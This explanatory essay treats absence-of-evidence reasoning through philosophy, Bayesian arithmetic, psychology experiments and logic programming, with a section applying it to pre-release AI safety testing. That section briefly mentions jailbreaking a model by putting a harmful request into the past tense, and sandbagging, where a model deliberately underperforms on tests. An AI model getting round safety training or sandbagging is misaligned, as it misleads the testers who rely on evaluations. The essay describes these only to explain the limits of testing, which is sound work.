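# Absence of evidence as defeasible evidence, in reasoning and in tests for dangerous AI behaviour

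## What it means to look and find nothing

An inference from absence of evidence concludes that something does not exist, or did not happen, because no sign of it has turned up. People often reason this way when they conclude that the keys are not on the shelf, that the train does not stop at Newry, or that a new drug does no harm. Archaeologists, astronomers and doctors do so routinely in their work. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the inference is sound or a fallacy, and many now hold that it can be either, depending on the kind of search that preceded it. The question matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because developers test a system for dangerous behaviour before they release it, and when they find none, they have to decide what to conclude.

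### Four situations behind "no evidence"

Sometimes there is no evidence because nobody has looked. The essay *the phrase no evidence is a red flag* gives the example of whether King Henry VIII had a spleen. No scholar has published a study of the question, and probably no physician ever examined him for one, but the lack of studies has no bearing on whether he had one. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) explains why, using the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Someone who never looks at the snow has the same tiny chance of seeing tracks whether or not a bear came by, so failing to see them is no reason to think that no bear came.

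A search may also be incomplete. Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, imagines a file of blood tests from 10,000 New York restaurant workers, of which the reviewers read only 2,500, all from the north of the city. If they find no carrier of hepatitis A, they have learned something about the north but very little about the city as a whole. A search can also happen too early. In the 1980s British consumers heard that they could go on eating beef because there was no evidence that BSE, a brain disease of cattle, passed to humans. Diseases of that family take years to incubate, so in the first months of the epidemic the evidence could not yet have existed.

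A null result occurs when someone completes a search or test without finding what they were looking for. Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, use the examples of keys missing from a bookshelf and the planet Vulcan, which astronomers proposed to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit but failed to find. Cummings adds the example of a drug trial with 10,000 subjects in five countries, in which a panel of pharmacologists reviews the results and finds no harm. Each of these results gives some support to the conclusion that the thing is absent, and how much depends on the quality of the search.

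A null result differs from an observation that is incompatible with presence. Suppose the timetable for the Belfast to Dublin train lists only Dundalk and Drogheda as stops. Looking for Newry in it produces a null result. A note that the train runs non-stop from Belfast to Dundalk would strengthen the case that it doesn't stop at Newry, because Newry is on the line between those two stations and the note cannot be true if the train stops there. The note could be a misprint, but a reader who trusts it no longer has to ask whether the list of stops is complete.

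### The missing premise

A woman sitting under a tin roof hears nothing and concludes that it is not raining. She also has no evidence of a storm on Jupiter and concludes that there isn't one. Both arguments infer that something is absent from a lack of evidence for it, but the first is good and the second is worthless. Rain on tin is loud, so she would have heard it, but she would not hear a storm on Jupiter however long it lasted.

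The two arguments differ in a premise that neither states, which is that if the claim were true, I would have evidence of it. The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote on these arguments for more than thirty years, used that conditional to test whether they are fallacious. Stephens shows that adding this premise gives the reasoning one of the oldest valid forms in logic: if it were raining, she would hear it; she does not hear it; so it is not raining. Any doubt must then be about the premise.

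The premise is more about the searcher and her position than about the weather. She needs to be right about her hearing, the roof and how rain sounds on it. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* treats reasoning about absence as closely tied to self-knowledge. The premise can also fail without any visible change. Stephens supposes that a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin. The snow is as smooth as before, but it is no longer evidence that no bear has been there.

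*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* contends that some arguments of this kind are cogent even where the missing premise need not hold. Walton himself included an example that seems to fit, the advice to assume that a gun is loaded if you do not know that it is unloaded. Someone across the room could not tell either way, so the premise is false, but the advice is still excellent. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, replies that this is advice about what to do, and that a sensible person infers only that the gun might be loaded. Hinton's distinction between belief and action seems right. It implies that after a null result it can be reasonable to believe that a danger is absent and still act as though it were present, if a mistake would be grave enough.

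### The motto and the fallacy

People often object to this way of reasoning with the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." The American astronomer Carl Sagan used it in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995) against the view that there is no intelligent life elsewhere because nobody has found any. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used it in June 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Many credit the phrase to Sagan, but a 1971 NASA study had already credited it to the British astronomer Martin Rees.

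The phrase is older than both astronomers. O'Toole (2014), in *completing "absence of evidence..."*, found a near version in the *Live Stock Journal* of 1891, where a writer distinguishes absence of evidence from evidence of absence. Goranson (2010), in *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence (antedated to 1895)*, found the full wording in *The Glacialists' Magazine* for December 1895. Brewer, in *ancient plates and pirate anchors*, describes the dispute behind it, which was about how large boulders had ended up far from their place of origin. Thomas Sheppard thought that glaciers had carried them. Henry Howorth thought that Danish pirates had used them as anchors, and he pointed out that there was no terminal moraine, the heap of sediment that a glacier pushes up at its front. Sheppard answered that a missing moraine did not rule out an ice sheet, and quoted the phrase as a remark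 of the Scottish geologist Dugald Bell. Brewer has not found it in Bell's publications, so its author remains uncertain.

Bell did not follow it himself. In 1897 he argued that the sea had never risen as high over Scotland as some colleagues supposed, because it would have left beaches and wave-worn cliffs all over the country, and there were none. This argument has the same form as the one about the tin roof.

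The philosopher Jonathan Adler called the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" "false in both detail and in spirit", but Stephens finds two readings on which it is true: failing to find a thing does not deductively prove that it is absent, and not having looked is no evidence at all. But when someone has looked for a sign that is more probable if the thing is present than if it is absent, failing to find the sign makes absence more probable. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the null result is under each hypothesis.

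Logic textbooks list a related fallacy, the argument from ignorance (*argumentum ad ignorantiam*), which concludes that a claim is true because there is no evidence against it, or false because there is no evidence for it. Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance*, an entry in an online guide to fallacies, illustrates the first form with Senator Joseph McCarthy, who gave the US Senate a list of supposed Communists in the State Department. He admitted that he had little information about the man listed as Case 40, except that there was "nothing in the files to disprove his Communist connections". Nobody would expect a file to contain such a disproof, whether or not the man was a Communist.

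The Latin name comes from John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* of 1690, where it refers to a way debaters bully an opponent, by requiring the opponent to "admit what they allege as a Proof, or to assign a better". Hinton points out that Locke's sentence does not mention missing evidence. It describes an unfair shift of the burden of proof, as in "have you got a better idea?"

Some philosophers would reject the modern argument entirely. Richard Robinson wrote in 1971 that ignorance is a good reason to suspend judgement but not to take sides. His objection is sound against McCarthy and the woman's views on Jupiter. It doesn't apply to the tin roof, where she relies on knowing that she would have heard the rain.

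### What makes an inference defeasible

A defeasible inference is reasonable on present information but may have to be withdrawn when more arrives. In a deductive proof, no further fact can undermine the conclusion while the premises stand. If all whales are mammals and this animal is a whale, it is a mammal. A traveller who concludes from the timetable that the train does not stop at Newry is making a defeasible inference. If she learns that the timetable is out of date or missing a page, she should give up the conclusion, even though she has still never seen a train stop there.

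New information can also contradict the conclusion itself, not just break its link to the evidence, as an out-of-date timetable does. Biologists reasonably concluded that the coelacanth, a large fish, had died out in the Cretaceous period, because it was missing from later rocks and nobody had found a living one. They were proved wrong in 1938, when a live coelacanth was caught off the coast of South Africa.

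Calling an inference defeasible is therefore not a criticism of it. Cummings reports a survey of 879 members of the British public, in which one man was asked about a food additive that had been used for forty years and tested many times, with no known ill effects. He wrote that this suggested the additive was safe but did not prove it, which is a clear description of a defeasible inference. A reader of Fallacy Files made the same point about the Loch Ness monster, saying that nobody has strictly proved she does not exist, but it would be mad to plan on her existence.

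### Tests of AI systems

The AI models discussed here are general-purpose models, which write text and computer programs and can, with suitable tools, carry out long tasks by themselves. Each contains billions of numerical parameters, set during training, and researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, so they have to test a model to learn what it will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes the usual methods. A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks, which lets developers compare models. A red team is a group of people or programs assigned to make a system misbehave in order to expose its faults. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt its attack to the system it is testing.

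Either kind of test may measure a model's capability, which is what it can do when someone makes it try, or its propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that testers who have seen a system carry out a task still know little about when it would try to. A model that never attempts a task may also be well able to do it. To measure capability, testers therefore have to draw it out, a process called elicitation. This covers the prompts, the tools, any extra training, and the scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it act in many steps. A single typed question is weak elicitation, and testers can make the elicitation much stronger by giving the model a place to run programs, repeated attempts and practice on similar tasks.

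Suppose a team asks a model two hundred times to break into a practice computer network, and the model never succeeds. The team can truthfully say "It did not do it in our tests," but that could mean several things.

A model that doesn't break in during two hundred attempts may be unable to, even with the best tools and the most patient instructions. It may also be able to but refuse because its developers trained it to. That refusal protects the public only until someone finds a way round it, which may be simple. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get past a model's safety training. A third possibility is that the model does break in, but rarely. A behaviour that occurs once in several thousand attempts will usually not appear in two hundred, and will then appear soon after release, when the public makes far more attempts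 than the testers did.

The remaining possibility is that the testers did not prompt or equip the model properly. It may have lacked a tool that any real attacker would supply, or the instructions may have been unclear. Transcripts only partly help to tell these cases apart. An outright refusal suggests that the model is unwilling to do the task. A clumsy failure suggests that it is unable to, but can also result from a missing tool or from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

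The argument from a clean test to a safe model thus has the same gap as the argument about Jupiter. It needs the premise that if the model were dangerous in this way, this test would have shown it. Bengio and colleagues warn against assuming this: "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". They say faults often escape detection, particularly when a red team has limited access to the model or few resources. They add that results vary with the team's members, their instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use. Testers also cannot anticipate, before release, every way in which a system may fail, so some dangers will go untested.

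Even a properly completed test can miss the fault in question. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well as their more reliable counterparts on standard benchmarks.

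## How much a failed search should lower belief

In the study of warm-sounding models, a good benchmark score was hardly any reason to think a model reliable. Other null results are much stronger evidence, and the difference can be calculated from three probabilities. The first is the probability, before the search, that the thing is there. The second is the detection rate, which is the probability that the search finds the thing if it is there. The third is the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that the search reports the thing if it is not there.

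### Why a null result has to count

Let H be the hypothesis that the thing is present, and E the event that the search finds a sign of it. The detection rate, P(E | H), is the probability of E if H is true. The false-alarm rate, P(E | ¬H), is the probability of E if H is false. Finding the sign supports H when the detection rate is higher than the false-alarm rate.

A completed search either finds the sign or does not. The probability of a null result is therefore 1 minus the detection rate if H is true, and 1 minus the false-alarm rate if H is false. Subtracting the larger number from 1 leaves the smaller remainder, so

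P(¬E | H) < P(¬E | ¬H)

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, then gives the probability of H after a null result:

P(H | ¬E) = P(H) × P(¬E | H) / P(¬E)

The denominator, P(¬E), is the overall probability of finding nothing. It is an average of the two probabilities in the inequality, weighted by the probabilities of H and its denial, so it is larger than P(¬E | H). The fraction is therefore smaller than 1, and the probability of H falls. Michael Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the "risk principle", because anyone who runs a test that might support a hypothesis also risks a result that counts against it.

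Stephens says the proof depends on three assumptions. The searcher must be uncertain about H, since someone who is already sure of it has no reason to look. The sign must be genuine evidence, that is, more probable if H is true than if H is false. And the searcher must use everything she knows, because background knowledge can make the sign's absence uninformative, as when she knows that a friend covers up bear tracks. Stephens thinks the second assumption matters most. If intelligent beings were more likely to send out random radio noise than an orderly signal, failing to hear an orderly signal would be no reason to doubt that they exist.

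### The size of the fall

Suppose an engineer tests one of 1,000 gas mains at random, and 200 of them leak. Before the test, the probability that the main leaks is 20 percent. Her detector never goes off at an intact main and has an 80 percent chance of going off at a leaking one. If she tested every main, she could expect the detector to go off at 160 of the leaking mains and stay silent at the other 40 and at all 800 intact ones. Of those 840 silent tests, 40 would be at leaking mains, so silence lowers the probability of a leak to about 4.8 percent.

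With a detection rate of only 0.1, the detector would miss 180 of the 200 leaks. The probability of a leak after silence would then be 180 in 980, or about 18.4 percent. That is only slightly below the initial 20 percent, so she would learn almost nothing from the same procedure and the same silence.

The calculation is quicker in odds. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. A null result multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate). For the better detector this ratio is 0.2, so the odds fall to 1 to 20.

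False alarms also weaken a null result, though usually by less than people expect. If the better detector also went off at 30 percent of the intact mains, the probability of a leak after silence would be 6.7 percent instead of 4.8 percent. The starting probability can matter much more. If 900 of the 1,000 mains had been leaking, silence from the better detector would still leave a 64 percent chance of a leak, even with no false alarms. Knowing that a good search found nothing is therefore not enough to tell whether the thing is probably absent.

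Stephens makes a similar point about the proof, which shows which way belief should move but not how far. He also suggests that the motto about absence of evidence is popular partly because of how researchers test drugs. Statisticians usually design a trial so that it will rarely show a difference between a drug and a placebo where there is none. This limit on the false-alarm rate, called the significance level, does not by itself determine the detection rate, called the power. A small trial might have a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a detection rate of 10 percent. If the drug had a 50 percent chance of working before that trial, a null result would lower the chance to just under 49 percent. A researcher could correctly call this evidence that the drug does nothing, but the evidence is so weak that the description would be badly misleading.

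### Missing fossils

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober examined weak searches of this kind in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). His main example is the search for fossils of a form intermediate between two living species, as a test of whether the species share a common ancestor or arose separately. Intermediate forms must have existed if the species share an ancestor, but they may also have existed if the species arose separately, because one species may once have looked more like the other than it does now.

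In Sober's model, *q* is the probability that an intermediate existed if the species arose separately, and *a* is the probability that the diggers find a fossil of it if it did exist. He assumes *a* is the same under both hypotheses. The probability of a find is then *a* under common ancestry and *qa* under separate ancestry. A find therefore favours common ancestry by a factor of *a*/*qa* = 1/*q*, however poor the search was.

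A failure to find has a probability of 1 − *a* under common ancestry and 1 − *qa* under separate ancestry. It favours separate ancestry by the ratio

(1 − *qa*) / (1 − *a*)

Because *q* is less than 1, this ratio is always above 1, so gaps in the fossil record do count in favour of the creationists who cite them. But when *a* is tiny, the ratio is so close to 1 that the gaps hardly matter. A find weighs more than a failure to find whenever 1/*q* is larger than (1 − *qa*)/(1 − *a*), which simplifies to *a* < 1/(1 + *q*). Since 1/(1 + *q*) is always above one half, a find weighs more than a failure if the diggers have no better than an even chance of finding an intermediate that existed.

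Two sets of likelihoods, both with *q* equal to one ninth, show how far the two weights can separate.

| | Thorough search | Poor search |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a find under common ancestry | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Probability of a find under separate ancestry | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Probability of finding nothing under common ancestry | 0.1 | 0.991 |
| Probability of finding nothing under separate ancestry | 0.9 | 0.999 |
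| Factor by which a find favours common ancestry | 9 | 9 |
| Factor by which finding nothing favours separate ancestry | 9 | about 1.008 |

Someone who began undecided between the hypotheses would give common ancestry a probability of 90 percent after a find in either search. After finding nothing, the same person should lower the probability from 50 percent to 10 percent if the search was thorough, but only to 49.8 percent if it was poor. Sober concludes that the motto is false as stated, and that people who repeat it should instead say that absence of evidence is often very weak evidence of absence.

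Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about gaps in the fossil record in his essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*: fossils form so rarely that one missing fossil means little when people have found many others. He adds that having no positive observations at all is a reason to worry. This qualification is useful because a ratio of 1.008 is negligible for a single search, but many poor searches can together provide as much evidence as a good one, provided they do not all miss for the same reason.

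### Disagreement about the detection rate

All of these calculations take the detection rate as given. Strevens, in a comment on Sober's paper, accepts the proof but doubts that scientists can usually agree on that rate. He therefore reads the motto as the claim that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. He calls a probability objective, roughly, when investigators agree on its value.

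An expedition might finish its dig without finding a fossil of a particular intermediate form. Everyone would agree that the probability of this result was close to 1 if the form never existed. If it did exist, the probability depends on where the animals lived, what preyed on them, how often their remains fossilised, and whether any of those remains lie where the expedition dug. The hypothesis that the form existed doesn't specify any of this, so investigators have to add auxiliary assumptions, and they disagree about which ones are plausible.

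The detection rate is then an average over the rival assumptions, each weighted by its probability:

P(E | H) = P(E | H, A₁) P(A₁) + P(E | H, A₂) P(A₂) + …

The engineer would face this problem if she thought it equally likely that her detector was in order, with a detection rate of 0.8, or faulty, with a rate of 0.1. The average rate is 0.45, so silence would lower her probability of a leak from 20 to about 12 percent. A colleague who trusted the detector would go to 4.8 percent, and one who distrusted it to 18.4 percent. Because a faulty detector is silent more often, silence should also make her slightly more suspicious of the detector, raising the probability of a fault from 50 to about 54 percent. The same null result thus supports both the conclusion that there is no leak and the conclusion that the search was inadequate. Strevens objects that investigators who agree only on the direction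 of the evidence have no common way to choose between such conclusions.

Strevens himself raises an obvious objection. The probabilities of finding the fossil and of missing it add up to 1, so anyone unsure of one is equally unsure of the other. Finds should then be no more objective than failures. He gives two answers, each for a different hypothesis.

If the hypothesis is only that the intermediate form existed, the false-alarm rate is zero, because there would be nothing to find if the hypothesis were false. A find is therefore conclusive whether the detection rate was one in two or one in a million, so investigators can agree on what it shows even if they disagree about the detection rate.

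This works only if the false-alarm rate is zero, and palaeontologists can misidentify a bone or fall for a forgery. Suppose one dig in a thousand reports the form by mistake, and investigators' estimates of the detection rate range from 1 percent to 50 percent. They will then disagree by a factor of 50 about a find, which multiplies the odds by 10 on the lowest estimate and by 500 on the highest. They will disagree about a null result only by a factor of about 2, since the lowest estimate leaves the odds almost unchanged and the highest halves them. By this measure, the find is less objective than the null result. Strevens's asymmetry returns if mistakes are far rarer, say one in a million, because then even the lowest estimate multiplies the odds by 10,000, and the remaining disagreement makes no practical difference.

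If the hypothesis is common ancestry, the false-alarm rate is not zero, and Strevens relies on a cancellation in Sober's model. The disputed chances that a fossil formed and that someone found it appear in both likelihoods, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio, which becomes 1/*q*. This requires the chance of finding an intermediate, given that it existed, to be the same on both hypotheses. Strevens thinks this is roughly true, because common ancestry implies more kinds of intermediate but gives no reason to expect more animals of any one kind. The chances do not cancel in this way when a search finds nothing.

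The assumption would fail for a householder trying to tell whether they have an infestation of rats or a single stray. A trap is more likely to catch a rat when there are more of them, so the quality of the trap no longer cancels out. Investigators also have to agree on *q*. Strevens expects them to agree when the rival is a specific theory of separate ancestry, but gives less reason to expect agreement when the rival is only the denial of common ancestry.

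He admits that, on his reading, however long people search for a thing without finding it, they get no scientific evidence that it does not exist unless they have searched everywhere it could be. He calls this "a rather extreme doctrine" and says he is interpreting the motto, not defending it.

The doctrine also requires more agreement than investigators need to learn from a null result. They can disagree about the exact detection rate and still agree that it is at least 0.8. If they also agree that there are no false alarms, anyone who gave the target a 20 percent chance of being present can give it at most 4.8 percent after the search fails. An engineer who has tested her detector on known leaks has such a minimum rate, though fossil hunters may not. Strevens's argument is therefore strongest against searches whose detection rate nobody has measured.

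### The sabotage that did not happen

The probability of H before a search must equal the average of its two possible values afterwards, each weighted by the probability of the result that leads to it:

P(H) = P(E) P(H | E) + P(¬E) P(H | ¬E)

Under the conservation of expected evidence, the average of the beliefs a search could lead to, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the belief held beforehand. The engineer starts with a 20 percent belief that there is a leak. Her better detector has a 16 percent chance of sounding an alarm, which would make a leak certain, and an 84 percent chance of staying silent, which would lower her belief to 4.8 percent. The weighted average is 20 percent. With the poor detector, the chance of an alarm is 2 percent, and silence would lower her belief only to 18.4 percent, so the average is again 20 percent. An unlikely result that would raise her belief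 a lot is balanced by a likely one that would lower it slightly. Nobody can therefore design a search that will raise their confidence whatever it finds.

Yudkowsky's example of someone breaking this rule comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. On 21 February 1942, shortly before the internment of Japanese Americans, Earl Warren, a California politician and later Chief Justice of the United States, testified at a congressional hearing in San Francisco. A questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had so far committed no sabotage. Warren answered that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", and that it convinced him the sabotage to come was "timed just like Pearl Harbor was timed".

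If Warren meant that the lack of sabotage made a fifth column, a secret group working for the enemy, more probable, he was wrong. Such a group might well hold back, but it could hardly be *less* likely to commit sabotage than no group at all. The lack of sabotage could count in favour of a fifth column only if actual sabotage would have counted against one, and any official would have taken an explosion at a shipyard as evidence for one.

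Some readers of the essay have defended Warren by distinguishing three hypotheses: that there were no saboteurs, that there were disorganised ones, and that there was a disciplined group waiting for orders. If these began with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the chances of a quiet winter under each were 100, 20 and 95 percent, then a quiet winter would change the probabilities to about 67, 8 and 25 percent. The disciplined group becomes more probable, as Warren said, but the probability that there were any saboteurs at all falls from 50 percent to about 33.

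This is a fair defence of his words, which are mostly about timing. It also shows that a null result can reasonably increase alarm, if it rules out one possibility and makes a much more dangerous one more probable. But the lack of sabotage was still not a reason to believe in saboteurs. Warren's confidence that they existed had to come from other evidence, and the quiet should have reduced it. The quiet also could not help distinguish a perfectly disciplined group from no group, since there would be no sabotage in either case. If someone believes that such a group will wait as long as necessary, no amount of peace could weaken that belief, and they should not claim that peace supports it either.

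### How people judge negative arguments

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary judgements about missing evidence follow this pattern. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued that the textbook examples of the fallacy are weak inductive arguments with no defect in their form. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) set out and extended this analysis in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* The analysis compares two arguments about a drug. One concludes that the drug is toxic because a test showed a toxic effect, and the other that it is not toxic because the test showed none.

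Suppose that the test has a detection rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and that the drug has an even chance of being toxic. A positive result then makes it 93 percent probable that the drug is toxic, while a negative result makes it only 76 percent probable that it is safe. With *h* for the prior probability of toxicity, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the positive argument reaches the more probable conclusion when

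*h*² *d*(1 − *d*) > (1 − *h*)² *f*(1 − *f*)

At an even prior, the *h* terms cancel, and the condition holds whenever two things are both true: the test is more likely to report an effect in a toxic drug than in a safe one, and false alarms are rarer than misses. Hahn and colleagues say that many clinical and psychological tests are like this. With even priors, the inequality is also Sober's condition in different notation, since his false-alarm rate is *qa*.

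The advantage of positive arguments depends on the prior, however. If only one drug in ten is toxic, a positive result on the same test makes toxicity 61 percent probable, and a negative result makes safety 97 percent probable, but safety was already 90 percent probable before the test. *Rational argument, rational inference*, a later review by Hahn and co-authors, therefore claims only that positive arguments are "typically" stronger, which it defines as holding over a broad range of plausible probabilities.

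Oaksford and Hahn's experiment used short dialogues on two topics. Participants found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, found 50 studies more convincing than one, and took account of how strongly a character in the dialogue already believed the conclusion. Hahn and colleagues then tried to repeat these findings with less obvious cues. They asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to read dialogues on four subjects: privatising public transport, cloning, international environmental laws, and whether language is innate. Each had a positive and a negative version. The source was either reliable, such as a research body, or unreliable, such as passers-by interviewed on television. The listener either was already "fairly convinced" of the claim or only "sort of believed" it. Participants rated how convinced the listener should now be, from 0 to 10.

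Positive arguments scored 4.53 on average and negative ones 4.27. Arguments from reliable sources scored 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21. Arguments scored 4.47 when the prior belief was stronger and 4.32 when it was weaker. All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction that Bayes' theorem requires, but the difference between reliable and unreliable sources was about nine times as large as the difference between positive and negative arguments. Participants evidently did not dismiss negative arguments as a class.

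Those dialogues left out the form of argument that most textbooks condemn, which concludes that something exists because nobody has shown that it doesn't. Hahn and colleagues point out that even this can be reasonable. For example, someone organising a picnic might say, "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has replied, this is no reason to expect Smith, but if everyone has replied, he is coming. Between those extremes, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies.

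In their second experiment, 72 undergraduates judged arguments based on a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. Each student saw only one form of argument for each source. The students always found both negative arguments, from no mention to absence and from no denial to existence, less convincing than positive evidence that the thing existed. But the argument from no denial, supposedly a fallacy, averaged 3.36 out of 10, well above zero. For the library it scored 6.16, against 4.0 for the argument from no mention. People seem to judge that a catalogue would have recorded that a book was missing from the shelf, so they treat the lack of such a record as evidence that the book is there.

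This also better explains why "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a bad argument. Textbooks often call it an illegitimate shift of the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues object that calling it this assumes the missing disproof is a poor reason, which is what needs explaining. They think the argument is weak because people have a low prior belief in ghosts and no test that would settle the matter.

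These experiments establish an ordering of judgements, but a rating of 4.27 is not a probability, and people could reach the same ordering by rules of thumb. Young, Madsen and Yousefi made a stricter comparison in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (2023). They asked 325 British participants to judge what someone should believe about a tax reform after a politician ignored a question about it. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member of the governing party, and the question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street.

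A government politician's silence on whether the reform had made the country richer lowered people's belief that it had, because the politician would have liked to say yes. Silence on whether the reform had increased the nation's debt made people more inclined to believe that it had. Both effects were stronger for the minister, who would have known the answer, and in parliament, where a lie would have been risky.

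Young and colleagues asked a separate group of 49 people to estimate the politicians' bias, knowledge and need to be accurate, then used those estimates to calculate what the main group should have concluded. The calculation accounted for 98 percent of the variation between the average answers in the eight versions of the story. Eight averages are not many, and a good fit to them does not show that each participant reasoned this way. The result does suggest that people infer more from silence when they more strongly expect the speaker to have spoken. People can make the same kind of inference from faint praise, which lowers belief in a candidate's merits if a candidate with real merits would have received stronger praise. Hahn helped to develop a Bayesian model of this case.

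### When nobody has a good argument

People sometimes apply the same reasoning to arguments instead of physical signs. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson held that he had seen no good argument for the existence of God, and that this was itself a good argument against it. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) showed that, under certain assumptions, having found no good argument for a hypothesis lowers its probability. They assumed that the number of good arguments is unknown, and that the more there are, the more probable the hypothesis is and the less likely a person is to have found none. They also assumed that failing to find one matters only as a clue to how many exist.

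Suppose a person thinks there are either no good arguments for a claim or five, and considers the two equally likely. She would give the claim a probability of 20 percent if there were none and 80 percent if there were five, so she begins at 50 percent. If there were five, she would have had a 60 percent chance of coming across at least one by now. She has come across none, so she should lower the probability that there are five to about 29 percent and the probability of the claim to about 37 percent. If she had read nothing on the subject, she would have had no chance of coming across one, and the claim would stay at 50 percent.

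Eva and Hartmann acknowledge that she may also have met no good argument *against* the claim. The same reasoning would then raise its probability, and she would be ignoring part of her evidence if she counted only the absence of arguments on one side. They allow the inference when someone has views about possible arguments on one side only. Hanson thought claims of existence were like this, because the case against green goblins, for example, is just the lack of any reason to believe in them.

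The lack of a good argument that something exists does not always seem to justify disbelieving in it. Most people disbelieve in green goblins because goblins were improbable to begin with and would probably have left some trace. Where neither is true, as with a small planet around a distant star, the lack of a good argument is a reason to leave the question open.

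## When absence may be accepted for the time being

A traveller who looks for a direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse and finds none in the timetable usually concludes that there is none, without working out the probability that one exists, and books a connection. If a friend then told her that he took that flight last week, she would drop the conclusion. In the late 1970s computer scientists had to spell out what justifies this kind of inference, because a program that answers questions from a database needs a rule for what the database leaves out.

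### The closed-world assumption

Suppose the timetable contains three direct flights: Vancouver to Toronto, Toronto to Paris, and Paris to Toulouse. In ordinary logic, nothing follows from these entries about a direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse. All three would be true whether or not it existed, so the answer is "unknown". Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called this way of answering the open world assumption. The alternative he proposed was the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever cannot be derived from a body of information as false. For a database D and a simple statement P, such as "there is a direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse", the rule is:

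if P cannot be derived from D, treat P as false.

A program that follows this rule will answer that there is no such flight.

The rule saves a great deal of writing. An airline that serves 100 cities has 9,900 possible routes, counting each direction separately. If it flies 300 of them, a timetable for an open-world program would need another 9,600 entries for the routes it does not fly.

The rule is legitimate only if the database is complete. Reiter wrote that anyone who adopts it assumes that "There are no gaps in our knowledge." If the compilers of the timetable left out a route because they did not know whether it was running, the program would answer that it was not, and nothing in the timetable would show that the compilers had not known.

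If the airline adds an entry for a direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, P becomes derivable and the program stops treating it as false. The program never stored the old answer, so nobody has to delete it. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of an online textbook on AI, calls a system "non-monotonic" if new information can remove a conclusion, which cannot happen in a deductive proof.

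Reiter also found that the closed-world assumption can produce a contradiction. Suppose the airline announces that it has a direct flight to Toulouse from either Vancouver or Montreal, without saying which. The program cannot derive that the flight leaves from Vancouver, so it treats that claim as false. It does the same for Montreal, and the two denials contradict the announcement. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database that contains no such either-or statements. The announcement shows that the timetable is incomplete, so the assumption no longer holds. Similarly, an engineer who knows that one of two gas mains is leaking cannot conclude that both are sound just because she has found no leak in either.

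### Negation as failure

Some facts follow from the timetable without being listed in it. Suppose the program also has a rule that a passenger can travel from one city to another if there is a direct flight, or a direct flight to a third city from which she can reach her destination. She can then get from Vancouver to Toulouse with two changes. Before the program can answer that she cannot get from Toronto to Vancouver, it has to establish that no chain of flights leads there.

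*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes a rule for inferring not-P when every possible proof of P fails. For example, a program checks whether a traveller can fly from Toronto to Vancouver. The only flight from Toronto goes to Paris, the only flight from Paris goes to Toulouse, and no flights leave Toulouse. With no other routes to try, the program concludes that she cannot get to Vancouver. Adding a flight from Toulouse to Vancouver would reverse that answer.

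Now suppose the airline adds a return flight from Paris to Toronto instead. There is still no route to Vancouver, so under the closed-world assumption the answer is still no. But a simple program may now search back and forth between Toronto and Paris for ever. Because the search never fails, negation as failure gives no answer.

A programmer could fix this particular loop by making the program remember which cities it has tried, but no fix would work for every such case. Apt and Bol (1994) point out in *Logic Programming and Negation* that it is in general undecidable whether a statement lacks a proof, which means that no procedure can give the right answer every time. Clark's rule therefore requires that the search has finished and found nothing, which a program can check.

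A finished search is not enough to justify a denial, because the timetable might be incomplete. Clark justified the rule with what he called the completed database, in which each "if" becomes "if and only if". The entry for Toronto then means that a direct flight goes from Toronto to a city if and only if that city is Paris. Clark showed that every negative answer the rule allows follows logically from the completed database. *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule* (Jaffar, 1983) proved the converse for databases of this kind: if a denial follows from the completed database, the search for a proof fails after a finite number of steps.

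### Default rules

Apt and Bol distinguish two reasons for this kind of inference. With a complete timetable, someone could in principle list every missing connection, and leaving them out is only a convenience. In other cases the information is incomplete, and people jump to a conclusion that they may have to withdraw. In the standard example, people who are told only that Tweety is a bird conclude that it can fly, and they change their minds when they learn that it is a penguin.

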